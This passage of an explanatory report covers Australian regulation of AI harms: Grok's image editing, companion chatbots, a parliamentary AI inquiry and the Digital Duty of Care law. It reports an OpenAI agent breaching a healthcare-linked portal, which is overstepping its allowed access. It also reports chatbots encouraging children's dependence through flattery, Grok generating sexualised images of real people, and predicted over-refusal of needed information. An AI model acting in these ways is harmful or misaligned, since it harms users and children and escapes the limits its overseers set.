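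eSafety also has some leverage over the companies that lead people to these services. It can order search engines to delist a service that ignores a direction, and it is examining whether app stores and search engines are meeting their own obligations. This approach has worked before. In 2025 eSafety found that OmeTV, an app that paired strangers for video chats, had failed to keep adults from contacting children. It then reminded Apple and Google of their duties under the app store code, and both removed the app.

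### Grok

Grok gained an "edit image" button just before Christmas 2025, according to Cyber Daily's *eSafety commissioner suggests action to be taken against Grok* (2026). Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI and built into his social network X. Users were soon making sexualised images of real people, mostly women and children, and posting them on X. Unlike a nudify service, Grok has many legitimate uses, so the obvious remedy was to restrict it rather than remove it.

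The Nightly's *Australia’s eSafety Commissioner ‘deeply concerned’ by sexual images created by Grok* reported that Musk at first reacted with laughing emojis to edited bikini pictures of public figures. X later apologised and promised stronger safeguards. Rintoul's *Australia’s internet regulator launches second probe into X* reported that Indonesia and Malaysia moved to suspend Grok, and that authorities in Britain and California opened investigations. On 15 January 2026 X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. The British regulator, Ofcom (2026), welcomed this but continued its investigation.

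X announced these restrictions about three weeks after the button appeared. That speed suggests the company could have built much of the protection before release. By late 2025, sexual images of real people were an obvious risk for an image editor because eSafety had already driven nudify services out of Australia.

The standard was fully enforceable by then. If it covered Grok, as eSafety believes, xAI had to assess the risk before adding a feature that could make illegal images more likely. It also had to tell eSafety about the plan unless it had reasonable grounds to think the button would not significantly increase the risk of explicit or illegal output. In January eSafety began investigating whether xAI had complied with the standard, after reports that people had used Grok to make child sexual exploitation material.

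A separate investigation into X began in 2025. In a letter dated 8 January 2026, published in eSafety's *LOG 181 Document Set* (2026), the regulator told X that child sexual exploitation material on the platform appeared "particularly systemic". eSafety had not found such material to be as readily accessible on any other mainstream service.

As of 20 November 2026, eSafety's public list of enforcement outcomes had no entry for Grok or xAI. A finding against xAI could lead to anything from a formal warning to a court-ordered penalty. To have a service banned, eSafety must ask the Federal Court, which it can do if the service has broken the rules twice and poses a significant risk to community safety.

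The Federal Court narrowed the rules that apply to X in August 2026. It decided that a platform cannot belong to two service categories at once, so only one code or standard applies, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court frees X Corp from second online safety standard* (2026). This may matter for Grok, which people can use both inside X and as a separate product.

xAI is also trying to hold a user responsible. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, called it the first such case and noted that xAI was facing other suits that blamed the company. The two positions are compatible, since a user can be guilty of making an image and a company can still be at fault for releasing a tool that made it so easy. Inman Grant's argument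 depends only on the second.

Even a finding against xAI would leave much of the harm unaddressed, because the standard does not cover sexualised images of adult women. eSafety still has to act on those images individually, after someone has made them.

### Evidence to the 2026 AI inquiry

Parliament set up a committee on AI in August 2026, and Inman Grant was due to give evidence on 20 October. In its submission, eSafety warned that extremists could use generative AI to produce propaganda cheaply, and that abusive partners could use it for impersonation and financial abuse. eSafety also conceded that it may be unable to have distressing but non-sexual deepfakes removed.

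The problem is the legal threshold for adults, which requires that abusive material target a particular person and be intended to cause serious harm to their physical or mental health. By January 2026, when it prepared the Senate briefing, eSafety had received 3,073 complaints of adult cyber abuse that financial year and judged that 2 percent, or about 60, met the threshold. Complaints most commonly fell short because the material was merely defamatory. A deepfake of a teacher making a racist remark could end the teacher's career and still count as only defamatory.

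One argument for keeping the threshold high is that a lower one would give a government office more power over satire and political insult. Another is that people defamed by a fake video can sue. But suing is slow and expensive, and a fake video can spread through a school in an afternoon. Safeguards in the image tool don't solve this problem either, because the software may not be able to distinguish a harmless face swap from a cruel one.

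The committee was more concerned with who checks AI companies. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to Australia's healthcare system, and the public did not learn of it until September. In October, the committee recommended in early advice to the prime minister that independent experts be placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

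The final report followed in November with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. One is to create a new safety regulator. Independent experts would address a weakness in the 2024 standard, which leaves each company to test its own models. But the government does not have to accept the committee's advice, and for now eSafety has to judge an image tool largely from the company's own records and the harm people report.

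## AI companion chatbots and the Digital Duty of Care

An AI companion is a chatbot designed to hold an ongoing conversation as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Inman Grant complains that companions can do harm even when they work as their makers intended. They seem human, agree with whatever the user says and encourage the user to keep talking. Using a greeting-card generator to make a fake nude, by contrast, is misuse that the company can look for ways to stop.

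A child could become dependent on a companion chatbot over months of friendly messages, and blocking bad outputs wouldn't prevent this. Red-teamers try to make the system send a message it should never send, such as instructions for self-harm, and they wouldn't flag any of the friendly ones. To assess the risk of dependence before release, a company would have to study how people's use changes over time. It has a financial reason not to study this closely, because it might then have to give up a feature that keeps customers coming back.

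### From a warning to binding codes

In February 2025, eSafety's *New safety advisory warns unrestricted chatbots threaten child development* warned that children were using chatbots for hours a day and having unmoderated conversations about sex, drug-taking, self-harm and eating disorders. Inman Grant said companions were "often designed to encourage ongoing interaction", which could feel addictive and lead to dependency. The announcement gave no figure for the number of children affected. It offered advice to parents and teachers and called on companies to adopt Safety by Design, but it was not binding.

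In September 2025, eSafety registered binding, industry-drafted codes on material unsuitable for children. They took effect on 9 March 2026 and cover pornography, violence, self-harm, suicidal ideation and disordered eating. A companion service must either prevent its chatbot from producing sexually explicit material or use age assurance, which means checking or estimating a user's age. It must also provide crisis and mental health information. The maximum penalty is now A$54.6 million, according to eSafety's *From homework to heartache*.

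On sexual material, then, a company can either make its companion suitable for children or keep children out. Neither option addresses the complaint about design. A companion could comply with all of these duties by never mentioning sex or self-harm, and still tell a 13-year-old every night how much it has missed her.

### What four companies told eSafety

In October 2025 eSafety sent legal notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. It asked how they were meeting the Basic Online Safety Expectations, especially how they protected children from sexually explicit conversations and from material about suicide and self-harm. A company that failed to answer faced a penalty of up to A$825,000 a day. Character.AI reportedly had nearly 160,000 monthly users in Australia in June 2025. Inman Grant said the companies had to show they were "designing their services to prevent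 harm, not just respond to it".

eSafety published a summary of the answers in March 2026. It listed these gaps:

| Gap | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robust age checks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No referral to crisis support after detecting self-harm in a prompt | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outputs not checked on every model | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts not checked on every model | | | Yes | Yes |
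| No red-teaming of every model | | | Yes | Yes |
| No dedicated trust and safety staff | | | Yes | Yes |
| No warning that prompting for child sexual abuse material is a crime, and no reports of such material to authorities | | Yes | | Yes |

A blank means only that eSafety did not list that gap for the company. The findings rest on what the companies told eSafety, so they don't show how often a chatbot produced something harmful. Still, a company has little reason to invent a failing when it answers its regulator, so the admissions are probably reliable, though the blanks are less so.

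The companies received the notices five months before the new codes took effect, so relying on children to enter their real birth date didn't yet breach the codes. The gaps in checking and testing may be more serious legally, because the 2024 standard already required high impact AI services to test their models and to detect child sexual abuse material in prompts and outputs. If Nomi and Chub AI were in that category, they were probably breaching the standard.

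All four companies made or promised changes after receiving the notices. Character.AI introduced age assurance for Australians in early 2026 and removed the chat function from its version for under-18s. Chub AI withdrew from Australia. Chai began requiring a paid subscription to use its companions, which may deter children without a bank card but doesn't check anyone's age. Nomi promised further age assurance. The codes were also about to take effect, so it's hard to say how much the notices contributed to these changes.

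These changes mostly limit who can use a companion. As eSafety describes them, none makes a companion less flattering or easier to stop talking to. That is reasonable if the main aim is to protect children from adult products, and Inman Grant did say that companions "really are not designed for children". But adults can become dependent too, and the companies have left the product largely unchanged for them.

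### Children who use ordinary assistants as companions

eSafety also surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17. It found that 79 percent had used an AI assistant or companion, and 78 percent had used an assistant, most commonly ChatGPT. Only 8 percent had used a dedicated companion, which eSafety estimates is about 200,000 children nationally.

Of the children who had used either kind of AI, 54 percent had done so for personal or social reasons, or about 43 percent of all the children surveyed. They asked for advice about their lives, discussed their health or feelings, or just wanted someone to chat with. Even if this group included every child who had used a dedicated companion, at least four in five of the group had never used one.

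Rules that apply only to products sold as companions would therefore miss most of these conversations. The March 2026 codes also cover other AI chatbots, but their duties concern particular kinds of harmful material. A better rule about dependence would be based on how a chatbot behaves with a child, whatever its maker calls it. Inman Grant had noticed the problem by March, when she said the lines between homework assistants and companions were beginning to blur.

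The survey is weaker evidence of harm because it counts asking ChatGPT how to make up with a friend as personal use, and that may be a good idea. Of the children who had used these tools, one in five reported a potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction, such as controlling behaviour, harmful advice or bullying, and 32 percent had shared personal or sensitive information. Twenty percent used AI at least daily. None of these figures shows how many children depend on a chatbot or see less of their friends because of one. In March, Inman Grant described companions as "entrapping and entrancing impressionable young minds", but when eSafety published the fuller survey results, she said many children were using AI in positive ways.

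Adults may also confide in general chatbots. The Queenslander reported that eSafety told the federal AI inquiry it feared abuse victims would turn to these chatbots instead of people trained to deal with trauma.

### A legal duty to prevent harm

Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care on 25 November 2026, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The Australian Government had earlier described it as a duty to take "reasonable steps to prevent reasonably foreseeable harms", including serious harms from AI features. Its May policy paper, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), applied the duty to social media, messaging, games and many generative AI services, including chatbots and image generators.

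Services must detect and reduce risks from harmful content, and give under-18s stronger protection against pornography and material about suicide and eating disorders. Smalley (2026) reported in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that they must also assess their risks in writing every year and identify major design changes that create new harms, such as endless scrolling. The yearly assessment must cover "addictive tools", according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). These requirements come much closer to addressing Inman Grant's complaint about companions than the codes did, because a company must consider how its product's design affects people as well as what the product shows them.

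The law follows eSafety's three Safety by Design principles quite closely. The duty makes the service provider responsible. Services must offer "user empowerment tools", including a way to turn off algorithmic feeds, and the written assessments serve transparency and accountability. Companies had been free to ignore these principles since 2018. But they still don't need approval before releasing a chatbot, and under the May proposal each service assesses its own risks and chooses its preventive measures.

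On 28 October, the House amended the Digital Duty of Care bill to cover AI companionship. Kate Chaney, the independent MP behind a separate bill on AI tools for making child abuse material, proposed the amendment, and the government accepted it. The night before, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had said that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be "a huge wake up call". The amendment expanded the definition of harm to include a chatbot that "simulates emotional intimacy" and also encourages a child to depend on it rather than on other people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). It doesn't stop children from using chatbots, as Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* points out.

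The wording describes behaviour, so it can cover a general assistant as well as a dedicated companion. Suppose a girl tells a homework assistant about a fight with her best friend. An assistant that comforts her and suggests talking to the friend isn't encouraging dependence, but one that tells her it understands her better than her friends ever will probably falls within the definition. Many chatbots will fall between these two cases because they are warm and always available but don't criticise the child's friends. A company can't easily tell whether a child is replacing human relationships unless it learns more about her life, which would mean collecting the kind of personal information eSafety wants children to stop sharing.

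The government proposed a maximum fine of A$109 million. It needed the Greens to get the bill through the Senate, and their deal raised the maximum to 5 percent of a company's global revenue. Information Age reports the maximum as A$109 million or up to 5 percent. The fixed sum matters for small companion chatbot companies because 5 percent of a hypothetical start-up's A$10 million revenue is only A$500,000, less than the maximum penalty for ignoring one of eSafety's notices for a single day.

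The Greens also won a right for individuals to sue over harm. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, said the original plan had focused on prevention and gave people no dedicated way to seek compensation (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). The prospect of lawsuits gives companies another reason to prevent harm. Suing over dependence could be difficult, since a family would have to show that the chatbot caused a child's isolation and that she hadn't turned to it because she was already isolated. So (2026) also reports that eSafety gains power to remove nudify apps, which would help with the fake nudes of adults that the older rules missed. The communications minister, Anika Wells, said the law would not cover low-risk small businesses such as a café with a website.

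Under the September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), the main parts would start 12 months after Royal Assent, the formal step that makes a bill law. That would be late 2027 at the earliest. The new system would replace the existing codes and standards and the Basic Online Safety Expectations, according to the law firm Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026). The chatbot codes of March 2026 may therefore last less than two years. A general duty can cover harms that nobody thought to list, but a small company can see much more clearly from the codes what it has to do.

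Inman Grant's successor will probably have to enforce the new duty. McConvey reported in October that the government might turn eSafety into a committee to enforce it.

### Would companies remove too much?

Google, Meta, TikTok and Snap told a Senate inquiry that the law could lead to widespread censorship. They argued that a platform earns very little from any one borderline post but faces a large fine if a regulator decides that it failed to prevent harm. Deleting a lawful post is much less risky, so if the law doesn't make clear what counts as harmful, the platform's safest choice is to remove anything that might be. Free-speech groups added that the bill gave the regulator too much power to decide what is harmful. A Google executive warned that the rule on age checks might force the company to shut everyone under 18 out of Gmail (Stan, 2026, *Australia’s online safety chief rejects censorship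 fears over new bill*).

A cautious AI company would have its chatbot refuse more requests. A boy who asks about an eating disorder might be refused information he needs, and a company worried about "emotional intimacy" might make its assistant so cold that he stops asking. The bill does exclude some material from its definitions of harm. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) examined how those exclusions dealt with public health, harm reduction, public interest and religious material.

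Inman Grant responded to the companies at the inquiry on 10 November. She said she had seen no indication, particularly over the past two years, "that companies are over-censoring". In her view, they were trying to show users as much content as possible, regardless of the harm. She blamed most excessive removals on automated moderation without human checks, rather than on pressure from regulators.

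Her reply is good evidence about the existing rules but much weaker evidence about the new ones, because those two years came before the duty and the Greens deal raised the maximum fine two weeks after she spoke. Her point about automated moderation also supports the other side a little, since a large platform that wanted to reduce its legal risk quickly would probably automate more. But the companies were making a prediction too, and they had an interest in avoiding the law. The European Union passed a similar law in 2022 and Britain did in 2023, and data on what platforms removed under those laws would be better evidence than either side's expectations.

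Inman Grant said that if lawmakers thought the bill too vague, a narrower definition of harmful content would help her office, eSafety, enforce it. That was a sensible concession, since eSafety would have to prove a breach and a company can contest a vague definition in court. The bill's definitions about hostile attitudes to women and gender equality were reportedly changed, but this didn't satisfy the opposition. Its communications spokesperson, Sarah Henderson, still objected to "undefined concepts of harm" two days before the final vote.

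The conservative opposition rejected the September draft from the start, arguing in the Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* that it gave the communications minister too much power. ABC News reported that opposition leader Angus Taylor called the final bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador, David Brat, objected to the bill's vague definitions and its cost to American companies. If the duty starts in late 2027, some companies may be tempted to do the minimum and wait for the election.

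### Examining the systems directly

Even a precise definition of harm is hard to enforce if the regulator has to rely on a company's account of what its chatbot does. To address this, Inman Grant called in November 2026 for regulators to examine AI systems themselves. Telecompaper reported that she wanted them to see more of the underlying systems and processes and their outcomes.

In the March report on companions, eSafety relied on Nomi's own answer to learn that the company did not red-team all of its models. For the models that a company did test, eSafety would also need to know what the testers tried and how often the chatbot failed. Nomi has promised further age assurance, but that too rests on the company's word until someone checks whether a 13-year-old can still get in.

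The new law may help investigators test companion chatbots. The Senate committee's report lists data access schemes and "sock puppet identities", which are accounts in false names, among the bill's provisions. An investigator could use such an account to pose as a child and talk to a companion for several weeks. This could show whether the companion turns the conversation to sex, or pleads with the child to stay when she says goodnight.

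It wouldn't show how many real children depend on the companion, or whether the company knew. To find out, eSafety would need the company's data on how long children talk and how often they return, and the records of any experiments the company ran on keeping them engaged. It would also need to know whether the company trained the model to make conversations longer, and it would need staff who could interpret the answer.
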